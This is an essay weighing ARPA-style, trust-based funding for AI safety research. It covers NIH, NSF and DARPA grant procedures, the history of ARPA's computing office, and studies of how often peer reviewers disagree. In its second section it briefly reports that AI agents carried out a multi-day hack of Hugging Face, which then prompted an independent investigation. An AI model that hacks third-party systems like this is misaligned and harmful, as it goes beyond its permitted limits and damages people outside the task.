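# Whether trust-based, ARPA-style funding suits AI safety research today

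## Peer review, program managers and two kinds of trust

In ARPA-style funding, one official holds a research budget, picks the people to support and needs little approval from anyone else. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department founded in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and renamed DARPA in 1972. During the 1960s ARPA's computing office gave a few research groups large grants that ran for years and paid for the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Some researchers, officials and donors now want to fund AI safety research in much the same way.

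AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (making a system behave well when its inputs are strange or hostile) and evaluation (testing what a system can and will do). AI companies do a lot of this work themselves, since a model that misbehaves loses them customers, but there are reasons to expect them to underfund parts of it. A company that funds and publishes a better way to detect deception in models helps its rivals as much as itself. Some of the harm from a bad model would fall on people who aren't the company's customers. Companies also can't investigate themselves very convincingly. After OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt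 of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder in the field. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. So a small number of people already decide where a large share of the money goes. It is much less settled whether they should have that much discretion, and how much freedom the researchers they pick should have.

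### How a panel awards a project grant

Funders ordinarily pay for academic research through project grants, each for a specific piece of work that the researcher describes in a proposal. In a process called peer review, other researchers in the field judge the proposal, usually by scoring it and discussing it in a panel. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and gets over 80,000 applications a year, uses a typical version of this process.

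NIH staff check that an application follows the rules, then assign it to an institute, such as the National Eye Institute, and to a study section, a panel whose members mostly work at universities. By law, at least three reviewers read it. Each writes a critique, scores the application on separate criteria such as significance and approach, and gives it an overall score for its likely impact on the field. These early scores determine which applications the panel discusses, normally about half. For the January 2027 round, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* keeps the share at a reduced 30 to 35 percent, because the agency expects well over the record 33,640 applications it reviewed for May 2026.

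At the meeting, the assigned reviewers discuss each application's strengths and weaknesses. Every panel member without a conflict of interest can join the discussion and then privately gives a score from 1 (best) to 9. NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.3 becomes a final score of 23. For its main type of grant, it also converts the score to a percentile, because some panels score more harshly than others. An advisory council of scientists, clinicians and members of the public looks over the results without reviewing the applications again, and the institute's director decides which to fund.

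By law the decision belongs to the director, but in practice it used to depend heavily on the score. Around half of the institutes set a payline, a cutoff that might, for example, let through the best 17 percent of applications. NIH (2025) told the institutes to stop relying on paylines starting with the January 2026 round. In August, NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) requested comment on a proposal to withhold the overall score from both applicants and NIH's own program staff. They would see "Most Competitive" for the top quarter of applications or "Competitive" for the next quarter, along with the written critiques, and staff would use their own judgment within those wide bands.

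The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across most other fields, already treated outside reviews as advice. Under NSF's *Merit Review Process*, a program officer reads the reviews and recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. The process can take up to six months. In a December 2025 staff memo, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two and announced that officers could recommend an award without a panel discussion. The formal notice, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), allows NSF's own staff to do one of the two reviews. NSF made the changes mostly for practical reasons, since it had lost staff and had a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. Officers are still supervised. Even for conferences and workshops costing up to $200,000, where NSF dropped outside review,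 its chief science officer still gives final approval.

American peer review is therefore looser in late 2026 than people usually picture it. But the researcher still proposes the project, and the officer still chooses among the proposals that come in.

### How a program manager awards money

A DARPA program manager designs a research program, picks whom to fund and can stop the funding. Jinendra Ranka, a program manager there between 2008 and 2013, describes this sequence from experience in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*.

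A program starts with an idea that the manager wants to pursue. The manager studies what present methods can't do and what the physics allows, and may pay for a "seedling", a quick study meant to show that the idea isn't hopeless. To persuade the agency's director, the manager must then answer eight questions named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* still puts these questions at the start of every program. The manager has to state the goal without jargon, then explain how people do it today, what is new in the approach, and who cares. The other questions cover risk, cost, time, and the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether the program has worked. Approval can take weeks, and sometimes years.

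After approval, the manager spends about a month writing a public announcement, and teams then have 45 to 60 days to send in proposals. The manager and a team of government experts evaluate them for about two months, and contracts take another three. Ranka estimates about six months for the whole process, though the steps listed add up to closer to eight. Programs typically run for four to six years, during which the manager has wide control over budget and direction. The director and the head of the manager's office act like a company's board, comparing progress with the metrics the manager promised and ending programs that fall short. Managers start on a two-year contract, and most stay for three to five years.

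No panel of outside researchers ranks the proposals, but the manager's discretion is limited. DARPA's (2023) staff guide to public announcements requires every proposal to be judged on scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and realistic cost, though a manager may add other criteria. Managers may not pass one team's ideas to another, and they must share with all teams whatever one team learns about the program's goals. The process was less formal in the 1960s, when an official might phone a researcher and come to an understanding. The proposal that followed was "essentially approved before it came through the door", according to the historians Roland and Shiman, whom Gilliam (2025) quotes in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*.

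### Trust in the manager and trust in the grantee

The phrase "ARPA-style" conflates two kinds of trust. Trust in the program manager means the funding body lets one person choose projects with little review from above or outside. Trust in the grantee means the funded group may choose and change its own research, with few conditions and little reporting. A funder can extend either kind of trust without the other.

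| | Little trust in the grantee | Much trust in the grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Much trust in the program manager | DARPA today | ARPA's computing office in the 1960s |
| Little trust in the program manager | Standard project grant | Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigator award |

ARPA's computing office had both kinds. Its head chose the groups, and the groups then had a good deal of room. Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at the contractor BBN, recalled in a 1990 interview that BBN could pick a computer for the network because it was good enough, without proving that it was the most cost-effective choice, and that the firm filed no monthly spending reports. (BBN had won that particular contract in a competition, so even the old ARPA didn't settle everything by phone.)

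DARPA today still relies on strong program managers, and it monitors grantees closely through milestones, results agreed in advance that determine further payment. A known weakness of milestones is that contractors can try to meet them with as little new technology as possible. According to Gilliam, Martin Marietta did this in the Autonomous Land Vehicle project of the 1980s, after pressing DARPA for precise benchmarks. Milestones also let a funder drop a contractor, as DARPA did with Martin Marietta at the end of the first phase.

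The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research charity, does nearly the reverse. It appoints biomedical scientists as "Investigators" for seven years at a time, pays their salaries and research budgets, and lets them decide what to work on. The support comes to roughly $11 million per person over that term, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, a departing investigator gets two more years to adjust the laboratory and look for other money.

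A standard project grant places little trust in either the official or the researcher. Reviewers and councils limit the official's discretion, and the researcher is funded for the work described in the proposal and has to compete again after a few years. Both kinds of trust are a matter of degree. The recent changes at NSF give its officers more discretion but don't give its grantees more freedom.

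Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies DARPA, uses a different grid in *ARPA*. She sorts funders by where ideas come from (the investigator or the funder's mission) and by who steers the work (a free investigator or an empowered staff). HHMI and ARPA sit in opposite corners, with venture capital and the Gates Foundation in the other two. ARPA's position fits DARPA as it now works, and Fuchs lists "active program management" among the four components of the ARPA model, next to discretion in choosing projects. It fits the 1960s computing office badly, because a strong manager there picked the groups and then left them to run their own work. Someone who calls for ARPA-style AI safety funding could mean either approach, and the researchers funded would notice the difference within a few months.

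### What counts as trust-based funding

Trust-based funding places a high degree of trust in the grantee through long, flexible grants with light reporting requirements. The size of the grant doesn't matter. Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, but whether a grant like that is trust-based depends on things such as whether the grantee can drop a line of work and start another without asking the funder.

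The term sounds like "trust-based philanthropy", a movement among charitable foundations whose members urge donors to give unrestricted money for several years and to cut paperwork. The practices overlap, but the reasons for them are mostly different. The movement is largely concerned with the unequal power between rich donors and the community groups they support, while the case for ARPA-style funding is that it leads to more and better discoveries.

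A prize pays whoever achieves a result, after they achieve it, so the funder needn't trust anyone, but competitors have to fund their own work until then. A block grant goes to an institution such as a university, whose leaders divide it up, so a researcher there may have no more freedom than before. A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit, run rather like a start-up, that builds one tool or dataset too big for a laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. Its team usually has a fixed goal but can freely choose its methods.

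The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues for funding independent research organizations on grounds close to those for block grants. According to its *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), control over money works best at the level where people design the research. This principle can support either kind of trust, since a program manager designs the program at DARPA, while an investigator designs the research in a Hughes laboratory. IFP cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who credits much of the ARPA model's success to its empowered program managers.

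The Hughes award is a hard case for these definitions because a committee chooses who receives a hands-off grant. HHMI picks its investigators in an open national competition, with an advisory panel of leading scientists, and chose 26 of nearly 1,000 eligible scientists in the latest round. The award is trust-based, because the definition concerns what grantees may do after the award, however the funder chose them. Calling it ARPA-style would be misleading, since no single official makes the choice. Renewal is conditional on a scientific review, but the review comes only once in seven years, and the investigator can change direction in between. A donor can therefore give AI safety researchers long, flexible funding without leaving the selection to one person.

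### The argument for ARPA-style AI safety funding

The full 1960s arrangement, with both kinds of trust, needs a longer argument. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Panels cannot recognize the best work in advance. Any really new idea has visible weak points, and reviewers find it easier to attack those than to see what the idea might become. IFP refers to studies in which federal funding decisions stayed risk-averse even under a mandate to fund innovative research.
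2. Insiders can recognize good people. A program manager who talks to researchers all the time learns who can deliver, even when nobody can tell which project will work.
3. Freedom and time raise the odds of a large advance. Able people who needn't defend a plan every year can follow a surprising result or abandon a dead end.
4. Mistakes are affordable. Ranka reckons that five or ten DARPA programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users, and a single large success can pay for many failures.
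5. Funders can keep the arrangement honest. Short terms for managers, and a director who can end programs, guard against favoritism and waste without a vote on every grant.

Therefore, funders of AI safety research should give capable program managers a budget and wide discretion, and those managers should give capable groups long-term, flexible funding.

The claims that panels fail and that insiders judge people well are reasons to trust the manager, while the claim that AI safety groups do better when funders leave them alone is a reason to trust the grantee. Someone who accepts the first two claims but doubts the third has an argument for something like today's DARPA. Someone who accepts the third but doubts that any one insider judges people well enough will favor something close to the Hughes model. The claim about honesty matters most when a funder wants to trust both the manager and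 the grantee, because then neither a panel nor a missed milestone will expose a bad choice.

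## How ARPA's computing office gave out money, 1962 to 1975

People who ask for funding like the old ARPA's usually have in mind the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which ARPA set up in 1962 to support computing research. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had taken up computers at MIT and then at the Cambridge firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, brought him in that October to run a group on command and control, the work of getting information to commanders and sending out their orders. Computers at the time mostly processed work in batches and returned the results later. Licklider wanted people to sit at a console and get answers while they were still thinking about the question. He decided that command and control depended on this, and he spent the money accordingly.

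### Project MAC, from idea to money

Licklider's first large award went to MIT in 1963, for Project MAC. Its core was a time-sharing system, in which one expensive computer switches among its users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves.

There was no competition for the award. Licklider went to people he knew or had heard were good. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he called himself a good picker of people. Ten years before the award, when he was hiring psychologists for MIT, he toured the best graduate schools and as a rule hired anyone who scored 85 or better on a test of verbal analogies, without caring much what they knew. He couldn't test professors this way at ARPA, so he relied on acquaintance. At BBN he had hired Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, as consultants. By 1963 IPTO was paying for Minsky's work at MIT and McCarthy's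 at Stanford. Licklider also knew Robert Fano, who wrote MIT's proposal, very well.

Licklider did require a proposal, and he went over it with Fano at some length two or three times. It was his first award and many people would see it, so he wanted something "statesmanly". It had to cover interactive computing and time-sharing, promise good researchers, and include a summer study for people from across the industry. He also had a condition that he kept out of the text, which was that MIT's people would help him by visiting his other contractors and by taking time off from research for meetings about where the field should go. MIT otherwise had a lot of freedom. Licklider insisted on artificial intelligence, graphics, and a program for modeling protein molecules that he expected to make a dramatic demonstration, but he didn't much mind which civil engineering projects were included.

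Researchers who were weaker at writing proposals got more help. Licklider practically wrote some proposals himself, because he couldn't get some good researchers to understand that a proposal needed milestones. So IPTO did put milestones in its paperwork, though Licklider seems to have regarded them as a Pentagon requirement.

According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, a project needed two approvals above the ARPA program manager, one from the head of the office and one from the director of ARPA. Licklider was himself the head of the office, so his projects needed only the approval of the director, Ruina, who spent most of his time on missile defense. No outside panel scored proposals. ARPA could also use money that didn't lapse at the end of the fiscal year, accept unsolicited proposals, sign contracts without competition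 and commit funds several years ahead. Other agencies already had these powers, and ARPA's contribution was to use them freely and together.

MIT's Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Lawrence Roberts, who joined ARPA's computing office (IPTO) at the end of 1966 and later ran it, found that the project was funded three years ahead. In *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989), he added that Congress didn't much like this. The advance funding meant that MIT didn't have to defend a plan every spring, and graduate students could count on funding until they finished their degrees.

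In return, the group owed progress reports, demonstrations and a good deal of its time. The Navy's and the Air Force's research offices acted as ARPA's agents and made sure the reports were written. When one was late, Licklider's deputy, Colonel Cleven, would visit the contractor, agree that everybody hated bureaucracy, and leave with the report.

Licklider required little paperwork, but he still made technical choices for the people he funded. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed to build an interactive workstation around a computer of his own. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a large time-sharing machine hundreds of miles away, at the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica. Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive. Licklider also had to show results quickly, because he had come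 for one year and stayed for two, which he thought too short for anything significant. He therefore funded work already under way and helped to finish it. One example was MIT's first time-sharing system, which the Navy had funded, according to Licklider, or the National Science Foundation, according to the National Research Council.

### Budgets and the largest recipients

IPTO was a small office inside ARPA. Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, puts its 1963 budget at about $12 million, less than 5 percent of ARPA's total. That is roughly $110 million to $120 million in today's dollars.

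| Year | IPTO budget | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $9 million | National Research Council |
| 1963 | about $12 million | Russell |
| 1965 | $15 million | National Research Council |
| 1967 | $18 million | Congressional records shown to Roberts |
| 1970 | $23 million | National Research Council |
| 1971 | about $28 million | Congressional records shown to Roberts |
| About 1973 | about $50 million | Roberts, from memory |

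The last row doesn't fit the others well. When his interviewer showed him the congressional figures, Roberts insisted that the office's budget had been about $50 million for a couple of years before he left in 1973, and guessed that the records left out a category of money. He may be right, since he admitted to moving projects between budget categories according to what appealed to Congress, but the lower figures are documented.

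Project MAC's $25 million averaged a little over $3 million a year, about a quarter of IPTO's budget in 1963 and about a seventh in 1970. MIT's full share was larger, because IPTO also paid for computing research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center outside Boston. Licklider's first list of recipients, in 1963, had nine names: MIT, Stanford, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon), Berkeley, UCLA, and four companies and research institutes. Eight of the nine were doing work related to time-sharing, and four, including MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, had money for artificial intelligence. Funding for AI was even more concentrated. A planning note from the spring of 1975 includes a guess, marked with a question mark, that ARPA supplied 75 percent of all support for AI.

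Roberts kept only two or three staff in the office, later about four, and each handled roughly $10 million to $20 million. In the armed services' research programs, he had found officers with perhaps $200,000 a year to give out in pieces of $10,000. He reasoned that such an officer was in effect managing three people, so the job attracted someone fit to manage three people, and the decisions were only as good as that person could make. He concluded that a funder had to offer a large budget to attract a first-rate manager, which meant not spreading the money over a large staff. Roberts looked for bright younger people who would come for three to five years and then leave.

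### Centers of excellence and the people who met there

Licklider wanted a few places with enough good people and enough steady money to produce more good people. Fano, whom Russell quotes, remembered the phrase "center of excellence" and the idea of a place "where you breed very good genius". Ruina approved the idea, and so did Eugene Fubini, the official between ARPA's director and the Secretary of Defense. Because ARPA served the military and not American science, it didn't have to spread its grants around the country, as the National Science Foundation did. Taylor, the third head of IPTO, said he couldn't remember ever funding an individual's own work. He thought lone researchers could find other backers, and what IPTO wanted to build took teams.

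IPTO's grants were large and loose enough that some money was left over. According to Gilliam, IPTO asked its centers directly for particular projects, but the departments could spend what remained on their own interests. One drawback, which IPTO may not have intended, was that ARPA trained a generation of students at a few universities but did little to help them carry on the same work at others. The National Research Council sees an accidental benefit in this, because the graduates scattered and took the new tools into civilian work.

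IPTO also held a meeting every year where the principal investigators, the lead researchers on each award, presented their work and argued about it. It held separate conferences for graduate students. Licklider and his successors traveled constantly to the laboratories. Asked how much he had chosen the topics and how much the researchers had, Licklider said the two shares didn't have to add up to one, because on his visits he both picked up ideas and told people what he needed.

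The meetings served partly as peer review. Roberts tried ideas out on the principal investigators before committing money, partly to make sure nobody had already done the work. He thought most of them probably never noticed they were reviewing anything. But these reviewers all got their funding from the same budget. When Roberts presented his plan for a computer network at the 1967 meeting in Michigan, most of them didn't want it, since it meant sharing their machines with strangers. They also disliked the ILLIAC IV, a giant supercomputer project at the University of Illinois, which they saw as taking money they could have had, but Roberts overruled them on both.

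Roberts was quite willing to push grantees around. He told the universities that IPTO wouldn't buy them new computers until they had used up the computing capacity available over the network. He told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, because he didn't want to pay for improvements of 10 percent. This upset the researchers and the university's managers didn't like it either, but Roberts answered that MIT could fund the work itself. Project MAC was free to choose its own projects only while the head of the office agreed with the general direction, though that was still a great deal of freedom by the standards of a present-day grant.

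### Choosing the next head

Until 1975 the head of IPTO generally chose his own successor. Licklider thought his best act in office was choosing Ivan Sutherland, a brilliant young computer graphics researcher who was then a second lieutenant. ARPA's leaders had to make sure no colonel would report to him. Sutherland took over in 1964, and Taylor, who came from NASA, followed him in 1966. Russell writes that the first four heads all came from Lincoln Laboratory. Taylor did not, but three of the four is still a narrow pattern of recruitment. Heads chose their successors partly because few people wanted the job. Licklider said most of his colleagues would much rather spend government money on research in their own labs than spend years in Washington.

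Roberts was one of those colleagues. He refused several times, saying he was busy and having fun. Then Charles Herzfeld, by then ARPA's director, phoned the head of Lincoln Laboratory, which got about 51 percent of its funding from ARPA. The laboratory's head told Roberts that moving to Washington would be good for his career. Roberts went, and wrote his own job description there.

In the best-known story about the office, Taylor is supposed to have talked to Herzfeld for 20 minutes in 1966 about linking IPTO's computers and left with a million dollars. The rules allowed this, since the head of IPTO had to convince only the director. But Herzfeld already knew about the idea. Licklider had written to his grantees about a network in 1963 and had lectured on it at ARPA, and Herzfeld remembered those lectures, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, an online history of the office.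 Sutherland had paid for a network experiment at UCLA. Roberts and a colleague, Tom Marill, had already made two distant computers work together, though the telephone lines connecting them proved too slow and unreliable.

Roberts recalled starting new programs, including the network, with money he freed by skipping a year or two of funding for projects that Licklider had paid for in advance. He also spent 1967 on the network's design before anyone began building. The exact sum and the talk's 20-minute length are the least certain parts of the story. If the talk did take 20 minutes, it released money for an idea that people at ARPA had been discussing for about three years.

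### Why the Pentagon left IPTO alone

The office's freedom rested partly on a broad definition of "military". President Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1961 for better command and control, and almost any advance in computing could count as that, including Project MAC. Roberts believed that his work served the whole country, with the armed forces as one customer among many, and that everybody in Congress understood the arrangement. But Congress once turned down an ARPA proposal to research much faster tunneling through hard rock because the benefit would go mostly to highways.

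ARPA's directors protected the office as well. Ruina valued scientific merit above immediate military use and let his office heads run their own programs. His successors also moved money to IPTO from other parts of the agency. ARPA's total budget stayed at roughly $250 million, as Roberts remembered it, while IPTO's share grew from $15 million to $50 million, because the directors thought IPTO had the better programs and Congress liked hearing about them. The directors still reviewed every project and the budget.

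Growing budgets made the office head's discretion easier to accept, because he could start new projects without ending existing ones. Roberts remembered few painful terminations. He recalled that when a project ended, its leading researcher had usually left and the work had wound down on its own.

No other agency was competing with ARPA to fund computing research. Computing didn't belong to the Army, the Navy or the Air Force, so ARPA could fund it without offending any of them. The military research offices that might have been competitors were, in Licklider's words, "really our agents and our friends", and their officials met his office about once a month to compare plans. Most of these officials were afraid to fund artificial intelligence because they couldn't have defended it. Because ARPA had so much money, the Navy's research office was told that it didn't need more for computing. The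 National Science Foundation mainly helped universities run computing centers, which took $11.3 million of its computing office's $12.8 million in 1967. There were also few university computing departments to ask for money. Stanford and Carnegie founded theirs in 1965 and MIT in 1968.

Some of it was luck. A senior official in the Secretary of Defense's office wanted Licklider to spend his money on something else, and had a junior colleague draft a letter saying that the research had no real value. The colleague was reluctant and went to see Licklider. They agreed to forget about the letter, and nobody raised it again.

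### The researchers outside

Computer science departments that weren't among the centers complained that IPTO had unfairly overlooked them. Someone there could try to get a program manager's attention, but there was no deadline and no panel to appeal to. Roberts described the process as "very introverted": his staff went to MIT and asked what was new. Still, the University of Hawaii won a contract for work on computer communication by radio even though nobody at IPTO knew anyone there.

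People who came to the Pentagon with something to sell met Colonel Cleven. His job was to make them feel good and give them no money unless he saw something promising, which happened about once in 30 or 40 visits. Licklider thought most of these pitches were irrelevant or low-grade, and he was probably right about many. But he also turned down ideas he thought were good. One man had a mathematical technique for engineering that struck Licklider as great. Licklider couldn't tell whether it was original, and he was wary of funding too many things he didn't understand, so he sent the man to people with mathematics money. Because the office relied on one person's judgment, it could turn away good proposals that fell outside his knowledge.

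Licklider had come from BBN and, on principle, refused to deal with the firm's requests himself. When one of its founders came to ARPA to complain, Licklider told him to take it up with the director's office. Licklider had made this rule himself, and he did not extend it to old friends.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the defense authorization act for 1970. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", as quoted by Telepolis. At the time, students were protesting against defense research on campus, and the Vietnam War was reducing the Pentagon's research budget. Congress soon softened the rule and then dropped it.

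Telepolis treats the amendment as the start of the damage, arguing that research aimed at an application is no longer basic research. Roberts, who was running the budget at the time, remembered a milder effect. He maintained his basic research, and even expanded it a little, and added applied projects because Congress now had more money for those. He also rewrote his presentations to make artificial intelligence sound more useful to the armed forces. When the interviewer asked whether the programs really were supportive of military roles, Roberts replied, "More than they were before they were restated."

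The budget categories support his account of the direction of the change. The Defense Department labels basic research 6.1 and exploratory development 6.2. All of IPTO's work had begun under 6.1, but by the early 1970s 6.2 made up more than half of its budget, and it accounted for most of the growth after 1971. The amendment did its lasting harm more slowly, by getting officials used to asking what a project was for and how soon it would be ready. DARPA's total funding fell steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976.

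### Heilmeier and the Easter message

Licklider came back to run IPTO in 1974. Soon afterwards the agency got a new director, George Heilmeier, who had worked in industry and whose list of questions DARPA's program managers still answer. On April 2, 1975, Licklider sent a long message to the leading researchers he funded at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Utah, Purdue and the University of Southern California.

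Licklider's message is a rare account by an official of losing his discretion, written in the week it was happening. His group took it as an axiom that getting computers to understand language, or linking them by satellite and radio, would matter enormously to the military. Heilmeier did not, and wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed the work and would pay for it now. One colleague had said of Heilmeier, "I think we are slowly holding our own with George." Licklider called Heilmeier bright, energetic and generous with his time, and said the trouble was that the two of them started from different assumptions.

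By the Tuesday, the orders were specific that ARPA would stop funding artificial intelligence as open-ended research and redirect most of it to testing what the field could do for real military needs. The National Science Foundation or some other agency should take over the basic research, or at least a larger part of it. Some contracts would get extensions of about six months during the change. The AI budget wouldn't shrink for the time being, but it now had to pay for applications as well. Heilmeier's list of useful work for IPTO included reading Morse code through noise, picking out key words in a stream of speech, and helping another ARPA office with sonar.

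Licklider also conceded much of the case against him. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on artificial intelligence over more than ten years. When a director asked around the Pentagon what the country had got for it, most people answered "I don't know" or "nothing". Licklider could list results, such as time-sharing and programs that matched human experts at narrow tasks like algebra and the analysis of chemical samples. But he admitted that IPTO had always been weak at connecting with the Defense Department, and that its laboratories and the Pentagon's contractors wrote software in vastly different ways. The monthly reports and cost justifications that IPTO had spared its grantees wouldn't have fixed this, because the office lacked anyone outside its own circle who could say what the work was good for.

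He proposed a compromise. IPTO would keep pursuing large advances and would add an engineering wing, including companies and military laboratories, to put results into use. He told the researchers he wouldn't make them do work they didn't want to do, but he would press them in ways that weren't natural to him. He saw two workable choices for himself, to leave and fight or to stay and join, and thought that leaving suddenly would badly hurt the program.

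### Speech Understanding

Heilmeier and the researchers differed most over Speech Understanding, a program to build computers that could follow continuous spoken language. Roberts had started it, judging that computers would be powerful enough in about five years to use whatever techniques the researchers found, and that the search should therefore begin right away. He put the idea to the principal investigators one by one and used money he already had for artificial intelligence to find contractors. He then went to Congress with a package called speech understanding and asked for a larger budget, though he wasn't sure of the order of these steps. He had learned that Congress seldom paid for an idea but would readily add 10 or 20 percent to something that already existed.

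Roberts had told researchers that the program was a five-year research effort that might well produce techniques but no product. But he had presented it to Congress as a help to the military, as he had begun doing after the Mansfield Amendment. This did no harm while everyone understood the practice. By 1975 Roberts had left, and a new director took the military description literally.

Heilmeier was very cool toward the Speech Understanding program and complained that no military service was waiting to take it over. IPTO's packet radio project, which sent computer data over the air, did have an Army group that wanted the radios, and Roberts said that having a customer was always valuable. A few days before Licklider sent his message, Heilmeier relented enough to put speech-understanding systems on his list, provided there was a clear military use for them. The entry above it, for the much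 narrower job of spotting key words, had no such condition. Licklider's goal was still to let people talk to computers in natural, continuous speech.

Allen Newell of Carnegie, one of the researchers IPTO supported longest, later described the new attitude in an interview that Telepolis quotes. He said the director's message was that ARPA had spent $35 million getting the field started and it was now time to deliver. Newell remembered that some people at ARPA thought the talk of products was a tactic for keeping basic research alive, while others meant it. A researcher in 1971 could easily have dealt only with the first group and mistaken an official's tolerance for a promise from the agency.

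Both sides had a fair grievance. The researchers had done what their funder asked, and Heilmeier was holding the office to what it had told Congress. Under the old arrangement, the head of IPTO kept in his head both what researchers had been asked to do and what Congress had been told. This worked as long as he, or a successor he had picked, stayed in the job.

Licklider wanted to go back to MIT that September, and he feared that unless he first found a strong candidate to replace him, Heilmeier would appoint someone devoted to applications. Heilmeier chose Colonel David Russell, whom he thought he could work with. Roberts had brought Russell into IPTO as a manager years before, but Russell wasn't a computer scientist and Licklider hadn't picked him.

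## How peer review treats novel work and fields without shared standards

An official who wanted to choose grantees as Licklider did would have to explain why a review panel shouldn't choose them. The usual answer, that panels can't recognize the best work in advance, combines three claims. There is strong evidence for the first, that reviewers disagree with one another, and less evidence for the second, that they mark down novel ideas. The evidence is mixed on the third, that their scores don't predict results.

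### How much reviewers disagree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about quality, in the scores or the written critiques. An application's score depended more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

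When reviewers discussed grant applications, members of the same panel came to agree with each other, but separate panels reached different views. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

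The main objection to this work is that NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they came from roughly the top 18 percent. Reviewers who see only good proposals will agree less, just as two people guessing heights by eye will agree less about a basketball team than about a crowd in the street. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) studied the full range of quality, using 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Their estimates of agreement were above 0.6, which they call good, and they warn against reading zero agreement among top proposals as proof that review is arbitrary.

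A funder with money for one application in six has to choose among strong applications, and reviewers agree less about these than about weak ones. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones.

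Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to score 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down in their original form. Each proposal got about 26 reviews. They then estimated reliability, which is 1 if scores reflect only differences between proposals and 0 if they reflect only the reviewers and chance. With NIH's usual three reviewers, the overall score had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Unlike a real panel, these reviewers never met to discuss the proposals, though the simulated panels suggest that a meeting might not have helped much.

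Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count an applicant's papers and grants, which makes reviewers agree without making them right. Reviewers agreed much less about significance, meaning whether the problem matters. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers.

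Funders outside the United States have the same problem. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and averaging the usual three to five reviews per application raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Some reviewers are generally harsher or more erratic than others, but this accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so replacing or retraining reviewers would not help much. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

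The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where many safety researchers publish. Its organizers have twice sent a random tenth of submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent, in 2021. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent. Both times, around half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated its review.

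Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would have happened in 2021 if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Share of submissions | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | Improvement over drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or special notice | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
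| Those actually recommended | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also the borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

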